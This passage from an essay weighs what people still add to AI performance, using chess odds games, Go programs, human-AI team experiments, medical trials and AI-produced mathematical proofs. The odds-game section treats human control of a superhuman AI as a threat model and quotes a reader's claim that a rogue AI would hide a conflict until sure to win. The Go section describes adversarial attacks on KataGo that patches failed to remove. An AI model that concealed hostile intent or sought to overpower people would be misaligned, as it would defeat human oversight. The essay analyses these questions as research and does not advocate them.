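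Then the engines improved. Older ones searched enormous numbers of moves and judged the resulting positions by rules people had written, while newer ones, including Leela Chess Zero and recent versions of Stockfish, judge them with neural networks. Edwards writes that this changed everything within about two years. He thinks the main hope left for people may be very slow maneuvering in blocked positions. He tried it in a game in the world final, where he needed his opponent to advance a particular pawn several squares. Getting it to move one square took 37 moves. Getting it to move a second would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a player to claim a draw. He tried another plan, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

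Edwards won only two more games than he lost in that final, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with a margin of twelve. The latest finals have been even closer:

| World final | Result |
|---|---|
| 32nd | 119 of 136 games drawn |
| 33rd, finished August 2025 | 126 of 136 games drawn; all ten wins followed a player's death |
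| 34th, in progress in August 2026 | 54% of games finished, all drawn |

The 33rd final ended in a ten-way tie for the title. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) explains that the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event, and that the ten new champions were the players who won their games against him because of his death and drew all their others. Tani's 2026 report of the same title notes that every finished game in the next final was "unfortunately" a draw.

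The rise in draws began before neural engines arrived. Nickel (2015) complained about it in *Correspondence Chess* and proposed giving three-quarters of a point to a player who stalemates an opponent. In the forum discussion *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, one participant doubts that neural networks made much difference, arguing that an older version of Stockfish with eight hours per move would already draw at least 90% of its games. Edwards may therefore be blaming neural networks for part of a longer trend.

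People could still be adding something despite these results if chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe. Suppose a good player and an engine together never make a losing mistake, while an engine alone makes one in every fifty games. The player would then be improving the team's play, but two such teams would still draw every game against each other. An active correspondence player rated 2518 argues in *Is chess a draw?* (2026) that the skill lies in finding the draw.

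To measure what people add, someone would have to enter engines without human help, give them as much computing time as the teams, and start from positions where one side is slightly worse. Engine testers already use unequal positions to tell engines of different strength apart. They play each position twice, with the sides reversed, and count which engine does better over the pair. Stockfish's developers found that version 18 won four times as many of these pairs against version 17 as it lost. According to participants in Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, the federation has started a tournament with openings in the style of engine contests. It may show which teams are better, but it won't show how an engine would do alone, because all the players can still use engines.

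The safest conclusion is that people made a measurable difference for years after machines passed them, and that any remaining difference in top correspondence chess is now too small to produce wins. In experiments on other tasks, human-AI teams have had more mixed results. Chess may also put people at an unusual disadvantage, because an engine has the complete position, fixed rules and an unambiguous goal, and people have no information about the game that the engine lacks.

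### Playing without a rook or a queen

A strong chess player can make a game against a weaker one fair by starting without some pieces, which is called giving odds. Odds games are a way to study how large an advantage in resources people need to hold off a far more skillful opponent, which is a question about people's power more than about what they can contribute.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 when the engine started with missing pieces. titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100, at which the rating formula gives one chance in 1.3 million of winning an ordinary game against Stockfish. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding gross mistakes and exchanging as many pieces as possible, until the extra queen decided the game. When Stockfish lacked two bishops, titotal won about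 half the games. When it lacked only a rook, titotal lost about twenty games before getting a draw and played another thirty before winning one.

titotal used the results to criticize an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared people fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, who should expect to lose whatever the details. titotal replied that an amateur can beat even Stockfish with an extra queen, so a sufficient advantage in resources can make up for any deficit in intelligence.

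However, nobody designed Stockfish to play without a queen. It chooses moves that work against excellent replies. When it's a queen behind, every move loses to excellent replies, so this method does little to pick out the moves that an ordinary person would find hardest to answer. titotal suspected that a human grandmaster might do better in such games by choosing traps to suit the opponent.

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, have since trained networks especially for odds games and adapted the engine's search to imperfect opponents. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a test against strong players on November 29, 2025. Leela started 31 of the games without a rook. Its opponents were rated from 1900 to 2463, and many were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their ability. They each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and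 wins and draws earned prize money. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, in up to twelve games at once.

Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for 22 points out of 31. Under the Elo formula, scoring 71% corresponds to a lead of about 155 points. The average opponent was rated 2166, so Leela performed at about 2321 while missing a rook, a little above the 2300 needed for the title of FIDE Master. The five people who beat it all had an accuracy of at least 97%, by the measure that the website Lichess uses to compare moves with Stockfish's, while some players who reached 92% lost.

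In March 2026 Leela took on a harder challenge, starting without its queen against opponents who lacked only a knight. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the games, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. In the first 300 games, with about three minutes a side, Leela scored over 86%, and Kaufman added a second per move to help the humans. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), players with high titles then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, had a winning score, 20 to 14. The next best, Felix Xie, scored 25 to 32. Leela usually blocked the position until its opponents could no longer see how to use their extra material.

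Time to think made a large difference. Leela performed at 2909 when it played blitz without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50. That was nearly 600 points above its result in Jerusalem, where its opponents had much more time. Part of people's disadvantage against machines in fast games is therefore slowness, and that part shrinks when they can slow the game down. Kaufman estimates that at the pace used in Jerusalem, Leela without a rook is an even match for a player rated about 2400, and Leela without a knight for one rated about 2600.

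Leela's results weaken titotal's reassurance without refuting it. A large enough advantage always guarantees a win, since even a beginner can beat a lone king. But titotal underestimated how much skill can make up for, because the machine in the experiment had never learned to play from behind. titotal, rated 1100, won nine games out of ten against it with an extra queen. With the same handicap, Leela's queen-odds version is about even in blitz with players near International Master level, typically rated around 2400. The blitz speed explains part of the difference, but a safety margin based on titotal's figures would have been much too small.

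These results fit AI Impacts' remark that computers, which reached perfect play in draughts in 2007, could in theory still get better at beating imperfect opponents. A machine that already plays a game perfectly may therefore keep increasing its lead over people.

Some of these lessons don't transfer to conflicts outside a game. Both chess players see the whole board and know from the start that they are opponents, and neither can persuade a piece to change sides or invent a new one. titotal accepts that secrets, betrayal and new technology would favor the more intelligent side. One reader added that an intelligent AI would not reveal that a conflict had begun until it was sure to win. On the other hand, people might start with a much larger advantage than a queen, since an early rogue AI would depend on them for electricity and computers. Leela also practiced by playing huge numbers of games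 under exactly the right rules, which no one can do for a war or a takeover of the economy. The odds matches are good evidence that people underestimate what skill can do with few resources, but they don't show how large an advantage people would need to win.

### What people have learned from the machines

If superhuman play depended on ideas that people could never grasp, grandmasters should be unable to learn from it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself without any human games to copy. They looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, in four steps:

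1. They compared the numbers inside AlphaZero's network when it followed its chosen plan with those for weaker alternatives, and looked for a simple pattern that distinguished them. Each pattern was a candidate concept.
2. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.
3. They used the concept to train another program that didn't know it, and kept it only if the program improved at choosing the right moves.
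4. They picked positions that illustrated each remaining concept and gave them as puzzles to four leading grandmasters.

In one position, most strong players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to the first row and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. The grandmasters first attempted puzzles unaided and then studied AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, their moves matched AlphaZero's plans more often, and their comments suggested that they understood why the moves were good.

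This is some evidence against the idea that superhuman chess is incomprehensible. But only four people took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with that type of puzzle. More importantly, the method removed hard-to-teach concepts before anyone saw them. We therefore know that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but not what fraction.

The wider record in chess also suggests that people can learn from machines. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024) examines 2.8 million decisions by elite players and argues that AI has improved human performance more than it has replaced it. Elo ratings can't confirm this, because they wouldn't change if every human player improved by the same amount.

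Go players changed too, but not immediately. Karlsson, an essayist, draws on research by Shin, Kim and Kim to argue that professional play shifted about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, when an open-source program called Leela Zero appeared. AlphaGo had given players only a few dozen games to study. With Leela Zero, anyone could try out a move and see the program's candidate replies and its rating of each. If Karlsson is right, how much people learn from a superior machine depends a lot on whether they can test ideas on it and see its evaluations, as well as on how far ahead it is.

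This doesn't show that grandmasters have caught up with the machines or can improve the machines' play. When a person learns an idea from AlphaZero, human play improves but AlphaZero's does not, because the idea was already part of its play. Chess players seem to have kept much more of their ability to understand the machines' play than of their ability to add to it.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

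Go provides the best evidence that people can still see something a superhuman program misses. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and they capture an opponent's group of stones by surrounding it completely. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any professional. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though it otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

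It won by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo didn't recognize the danger until it was too late to save the ring. A reasonably experienced human player would have noticed. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in early 2023, without computer help during play. The same trick worked against other leading programs.

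KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested that repair and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Only some of the repairs protected against known attacks, and newly trained attackers still won most of their games against all three versions, often with a variation on the ring. Adding examples of a known mistake did not remove the weakness behind it, though later programs may be harder to fool.

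KataGo plays far better than people on average but worse in some positions. A person who watched its games and warned of rings would have improved its results against these attackers, even though that person would lose to it in any normal game. The warning would have been nearly worthless against ordinary opponents, because the dangerous positions rarely arise unless someone is aiming for them. So a small human contribution can matter most where an opponent is searching for weaknesses, as in computer security.

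But Go players had studied KataGo closely for years without finding the trick. Another program found it by playing millions of games. Pelrine could understand and use the trick once he had seen it. Another program could also have done the watching if its designers had known what it should look for.

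## What experiments show about people and AI working together

Someone who warned KataGo about its blind spot would have improved its play. Researchers can test whether people improve an AI's results by comparing people alone, the AI alone, and both together. If they use the same tasks and scoring for all three, they measure P(H), P(AI) and P(AI+H) directly.

### Helping a person and improving on the machine

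*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that had the same design and equally accurate AI systems. People tried to detect fake hotel reviews in one experiment and identified birds in pictures in the other. The table gives the share of correct answers, with differences in percentage points.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both together | Gain over people alone | Gain over AI alone |
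|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 |

The AI helped people with both tasks. But the last column, the human marginal contribution, shows that people improved on the AI's results only with the birds. With the hotel reviews, using the AI alone would have been better.

Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" for a gain over people alone, and "human–AI synergy" for a gain over whichever partner is better alone. Synergy equals the human marginal contribution when the AI is the better partner, and the AI's marginal contribution when the person is.

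Many experiments test only for augmentation, which means that people do better with an AI than without it. If the AI is more accurate than they are, people can achieve this just by following its advice. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask why a person should be involved at all in that case, apart from ethical and legal reasons.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

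*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments. As of October 26, 2026, it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents search for papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers, so the analysis can keep growing.

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy and speed, so to combine them the researchers converted each difference into an effect size, measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.61. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move an average person ahead of about 70% of people working without AI.

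However, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This result comes from the 171 comparisons, in 54 experiments, that also tested the AI alone. These were fewer than one in ten of all the comparisons, and the rest could not show whether people improved on the machine. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the gap to 0.20.

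Part of the loss may come from how the researchers calculated it. If a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will usually score a little higher by luck, and the team is then compared with that higher score. This bias matters most when the partners are close in ability, and it can't explain large losses where the AI was far ahead.

Several factors might explain why results varied widely between experiments. AI helped people more when it was better than they were at the task. This was mostly the case in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, while people and AI performed more alike in tasks that involved creating something. Teams also did better, even compared with the better partner, when people and AI divided the work, for example by subtask. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave explanations.

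Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory. They tested each factor separately, although experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. They also didn't correct for testing many factors, some of which will look important by chance. Dividing the work is a plausible way to get more from people, but testing this requires experiments that assign some teams to divide the work and others not to.

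The automation could also have introduced errors. At each stage, the researchers checked only 30 papers themselves, and an AI model from a different company checked another 30. Its decisions matched 90% of those based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. Because peer review is slow, many of the experiments probably used much weaker models than the best ones available now.

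The 2024 analysis by the same researchers covered 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. It found a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 compared with whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Since the two analyses share almost no studies, the loss is unlikely to be specific to one generation of AI. But their confidence intervals overlap too much to tell whether the loss is growing.

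The 2024 analysis also separated the results by which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. That shortfall is the closest either analysis comes to measuring what people add, on average, to the performance of a stronger AI, and it indicates a clearly negative contribution.

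Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another possible explanation is that the weaker partner was nearly always in charge when the AI was stronger, because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Almost none of these experiments tested the opposite arrangement, in which people offer advice and a stronger AI decides how much of it to use.

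### Trials with doctors

Medicine has some of the most careful tests, because researchers can give doctors realistic cases and have experts grade the answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the physicians without GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

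The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. They used the same cases and scoring scheme with 70 clinicians, but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions on how to collaborate. The clinician and the AI each analyzed the case. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed, commented on each diagnosis and invited discussion. Some clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

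*RareLens* (2026) tested a system for rare diseases under all three conditions, counting only cases that succeeded from beginning to end. The table compares the three studies, and its last column shows the human marginal contribution in percentage points.

| AI and how doctors used it | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Difference from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ordinary chat | 74% | 76% | 92% | −16 |
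| GPT-4, structured, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | −2 |
| GPT-4, structured, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% | −5 |
| RareLens | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% | −11.3 |

With the structured method, clinicians were no longer significantly worse than the AI alone. The two GPT-4 trials had different participants, so comparing them isn't a controlled test of the method, but it suggests that much of the loss in the earlier trial came from how doctors used the AI. Even so, the doctors mostly recovered accuracy that the AI already had, and they didn't improve on it in any row of the table. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in their review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, that clinicians with AI did not consistently beat AI alone.

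A later version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from April 2026 with a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. The researchers based 100 cases on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and experts rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. The 101 participating US physicians, none of them specialists in the fields concerned, each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they liked. A program that had been validated against doctors' judgments compared the plans with the experts' ratings. Plans lost points for harmful actions and for leaving out useful ones, with the largest penalties for the most serious errors.

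Physicians did better with access to AI, but they still scored below leading models working alone. Many made little use of it, and those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case. They often left the model's good recommendations out of their plans.

Wu and colleagues then calculated how the physicians' plans would have scored if the physicians had added every recommendation from GPT-5.4. The merged plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the model's answers, because the physicians had included some useful actions that the model had missed.

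The merged plans are good evidence that the physicians could have improved on the answers GPT-5.4 gave them. But those answers were responses to the physicians' own messages, and a better prompt might have drawn out some of the missing actions, so the plans don't show that physicians could improve on the model at its best.

### How a less accurate partner can help

Suppose a person and an AI both estimate next month's sales at a shop, and neither is too high or too low on average. The spread of the person's errors is three times that of the AI's. Variance is the square of the spread, so if the AI's error variance is 1, the person's is 9. If the final estimate gives the person a weight of w and the AI the rest, and their errors are independent, then:

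error variance = 9w² + (1 − w)²

| Weight on the person | Error variance |
|---|---|
| 0% (AI alone) | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 1.30 |
| 50% | 2.50 |
| 100% (person alone) | 9.00 |

The best mix gives the person 10% of the weight and makes the error variance 10% lower than the AI's alone. The person is much less accurate but still helps, because the two sometimes err in opposite directions and their errors then partly cancel out. Giving the person more than 20% of the weight produces a worse result than using the AI alone, and an even split makes the variance two and a half times the AI's.

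This calculation helps explain a negative average in experiments. With the right weights, adding a person's estimate to the machine's could never increase the expected error, because a useless estimate would get a weight of zero. A loss therefore means that people changed too much or changed the wrong things, though they may still have known something the machine didn't. In the example, the same person's estimate improves the result at a weight of 10% and makes it much worse at 50%.

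People can help less if their errors resemble the AI's. If the correlation between the errors is r, the formula gains a term, 6rw(1 − w), and the best weight becomes:

w = (1 − 3r) / (10 − 6r)

The best weight for the person's estimate falls to zero when r is one third. Above that, it is negative, moving the final estimate away from the person's. With a correlation of 0.6, for example, a weight of −12.5% would still reduce the variance by 10%, because the person's estimate would help reveal the error the two share. A program with good records of both partners' past errors could use a negative weight, but someone who simply mixes the two estimates cannot. If the weight can't be negative, the best choice is to leave out the person's estimate.

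In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) propose a similar threshold for decisions with a fixed set of answers. They argue that if the partners' errors are too closely correlated, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the better partner. Their simple formula for the threshold is reliable only for partners who do little better than chance. The theory also doesn't cover discussions in which the partners find an answer that neither had at the start.

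When people and AI talk to each other, they can easily stop judging independently. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little new information, whether it comes from the person or the AI. Everett and colleagues asked an AI to analyze each case independently, but in a sample of cases where it saw the clinician's answers first, its own list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with only 3% when the AI went first.

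The possible gain also shrinks quickly as the AI improves. If the spread of the person's errors is ten times the AI's, the best combination of their estimates reduces the variance by only about 1%, and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors eliminates even that gain. If the spread is a hundred times the AI's, the reduction is about 0.01%. This supports the claim that human intelligence would be negligible for tasks where people and AI estimate the same thing from the same information.

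But the calculation gives people's advice the same weight in every case, and people can add more if their advice counts mainly where the AI is likely to be wrong. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that combined physicians' diagnoses with those of language models on more than 2,000 cases. The program gave more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to sources that had been more accurate on other cases.

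Four of the five models were better than the average physician. Yet adding even one physician to a model improved the results. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. The physicians could contribute these diagnoses without deciding when to overrule the model, because the program combined the answers.

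### Learning when to intervene

Human-engine teams in chess beat engines alone for years, but the players had long practice and could see who won. Participants in most experiments have neither advantage. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice, and participants never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which they did.

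The table gives the average effect size against the better partner, with positive numbers for teams that beat it.

| Condition | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, so explanations plausibly help mainly people who can check how often the AI is right. But the evidence for this is weak. Both positive averages are compatible with no effect or a small loss, and no experiment varied only the feedback. Researchers may also have given feedback on tasks that suited people better.

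Berger and colleagues could follow participants from one task to the next in three of the studies. Given useful clues about who was right, people learned to side with the AI when it was the better performer. This can reduce the harm people do, but someone who only learns to defer will contribute nothing. To contribute something positive, they have to learn which of the AI's answers to reject.

Hospital records show that people change how often they defer to AI over time, but not whether they defer in the right cases. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. They rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right or stopped checking as carefully.

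The study also looked at cases in which radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported. In 54% of these patients' follow-up scans within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The AI may have been right the first time, but treatment could also have dissolved a real clot.

Even people who learn exactly when to intervene may face competition from other AI systems. Wu and colleagues found that a model improved medical plans by an average of 2.6 percentage points more when it reviewed another company's model's plans than when it reviewed its own. Different AI systems make partly different mistakes, so a second one can provide some of the independent judgment that a person would. Zöller and colleagues found that physicians improved the combined results of all five models in their study, so people could then still add something that the group of models lacked.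 But those models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the trial with GPT-5.4 did not test whether physicians could improve a group of current models.

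## What humans still contributed to mathematics and research in 2026

The doctors in those trials worked on cases that experts had already solved. Research should suit people better, because nobody knows the answer in advance and somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking. Mathematics is a good field for testing this, because AI systems solved many famous open problems in 2026 and there are public accounts of what the people and the machines each did.

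In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Claude and Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous problems were solved each year. The count rose from about three a year between 2015 and 2025, none solved with AI, to 13 in 2026, all solved with AI.

### Who did what in the autumn's results

The table compares three announcements. In each, a machine solved problems that people had posed. Lean is a programming language in which software can check a proof step by step.

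| | Riemann hypothesis | Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 20 | November 6 | October 6 |
| Who posed the problem | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Two computer scientists, 2008 | Many mathematicians |
| Human steering | A number theorist guided repeated attempts | Staff built a research system, which found a proof on its third day | Mostly one prompt per problem |
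| How people checked it | Lean | Lean and expert reading | Lean for about 45% of papers |
| Do people understand it? | Not yet | Experts do | Hardly at all |

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. If true, the hypothesis would limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

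Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the proof in a four-page note, which Maier (2026) summarizes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. The argument builds on a method that proved a related statement about curves over finite number systems, using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Equaling zero "many times over" has no obvious meaning for the ordinary whole numbers, so the decisive idea was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetrical functions from one group of symmetries to another. Alpöge credits this idea to Claude and writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

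Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a running column on mathematics and AI, nevertheless judges that the result seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. An earlier attempt gives this some support. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem, which Anthropic called an unintended byproduct of the original request. If Alpöge's guidance made the difference between August and November, the marginal human contribution was large.

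But Alpöge also used an internal model, which may have been better than the one that failed, and he may have had more computing time. To find out what he added, someone would have to run the same model for the same computing time without an expert. His part seems to have shrunk as the work went on, since he wrote that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

People did less during the search for a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which is about polynomials that take a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and return a number between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is how much the result tends to change when that bit flips. The conjecture says that if the polynomial has a low degree, meaning that it never multiplies many bits together, and its result varies a fair amount, then at least one bit must have substantial influence.

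Both conditions are necessary. The average of a thousand bits has degree one and gives each bit little influence, but it hardly varies because it is nearly always close to one half. A majority vote among a thousand bits varies a lot and also gives each bit little influence, but no low-degree polynomial can compute it.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) explains that he and Andris Ambainis cared about the conjecture because of a theorem they had proved years earlier. They showed that if the conjecture is true, quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with vastly fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. The AI's proof matters to quantum computing because of their theorem.

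In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence describes finding the proof with its own research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model. A Chinese news report adds that AI wrote the mathematical statement, the first draft of the paper and the formal proof (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想*, 2026). David Turturean, who built the system, reviewed the paper and takes responsibility for its correctness.

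OpenAI's model worked with even less guidance. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that it received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on 372 of them (about 9%). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the one embarrassing early mistake, a sign error. The problems that the model solved from one prompt needed no human steering. Steering might still have helped with some of the other 91%, and the Riemann proof is a hint that it can.

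The newest result came on December 4, when OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the papers construct "exotic" spheres. These match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean has confirmed the main result, but mathematicians have had almost no time to study the ideas behind it.

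### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Nobody has read the whole Riemann proof. Alpöge released it as an archive of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean code and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. He and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it was over 250,000 pages long and he chose not to publish it.

Mathematicians can still be sure the hypothesis is true, because a small program called Lean's kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes them:

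1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Checking the proof took about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

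Software did nearly all of this work. People's main intellectual contribution was answering the first question, which they had mostly done in advance. Experts had already carefully examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. People needed to read a few definitions instead of 17 million lines. A machine could examine the definitions too, and might be better at spotting mistakes. But the question was what people meant, so a machine could not settle it by itself.

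The same division of labor can fail when a machine also writes a conventional paper. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen of OpenAI's September result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Lean can therefore guarantee a theorem even when the accompanying paper contains a faulty argument, so a reader has to compare the two. More than half of OpenAI's October papers had no Lean proof.

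People have also begun to use AI to check human proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument.

### From a correct proof to one that people understand

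Alpöge's archive had almost no comments, so volunteers began by trying to shrink it. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that deleting unused code removed only about 8%, and that the reduced version never compiled. The volunteers did learn that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the archive. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, including established theories that Lean's library lacked.

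Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau of Anthropic posted a complete rewrite he had produced with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a second edition with explanations for human readers has about 300,000. The original archive corresponded to about 250,000 pages of prose, and Jay estimates that at the same ratio the compact proof would fill fewer than 1,300. A specialist could read that much, though a shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer.

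The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of traditional number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a 265-page version that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't prove any of them outright. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how well people had digested them and put the Riemann proof last. He added that mathematicians at least had a human author to ask.

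Experts understood the Aaronson-Ambainis proof much sooner than the Riemann proof. Aaronson reports that people have worked through and understood it, and four Stanford researchers are preparing a simpler account for specialists. The four had already solved a special case, so they knew the problem and its usual tools well. The Riemann proof draws on a much wider range of number theory than most single mathematicians know. How quickly people understand a machine's proof may depend more on how well they already know the problem and the methods used than on how clever the proof is.

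The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of OpenAI's October results, is a harder case. The conjecture concerns which problems remain difficult even when an approximate answer is enough. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward it for most of her career, and her husband quotes her first impressions in *Shtetl-Optimized* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper so badly written, with scattered claims and irrelevant citations, that she could not read it without AI help. She called the new mathematical code at its center "some alien craziness."

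She made progress by asking OpenAI's model Astra to gather the scattered claims into a usable statement. She also suspected that there was a proof using a more natural code. If she is right, part of the strangeness comes from the particular proof the machine found, not from the theorem itself. Her experience suggests that people can sometimes follow such work, but will often need a machine to explain it to them.

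### What mathematicians think is left for them

Many mathematicians have reacted with alarm. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. It also describes a talk that Ken Ono, who left academia for an AI startup, gave at Berkeley two days after OpenAI's Navier-Stokes announcement. He told some 150 students and researchers that they might be graduating into a profession "that might not even exist." They were angry and interrupted him so often that he couldn't finish a slide.

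In late October, Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford convened a meeting at the Royal Society in London, which more than 750 people followed online. Green opened by saying that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat," according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*

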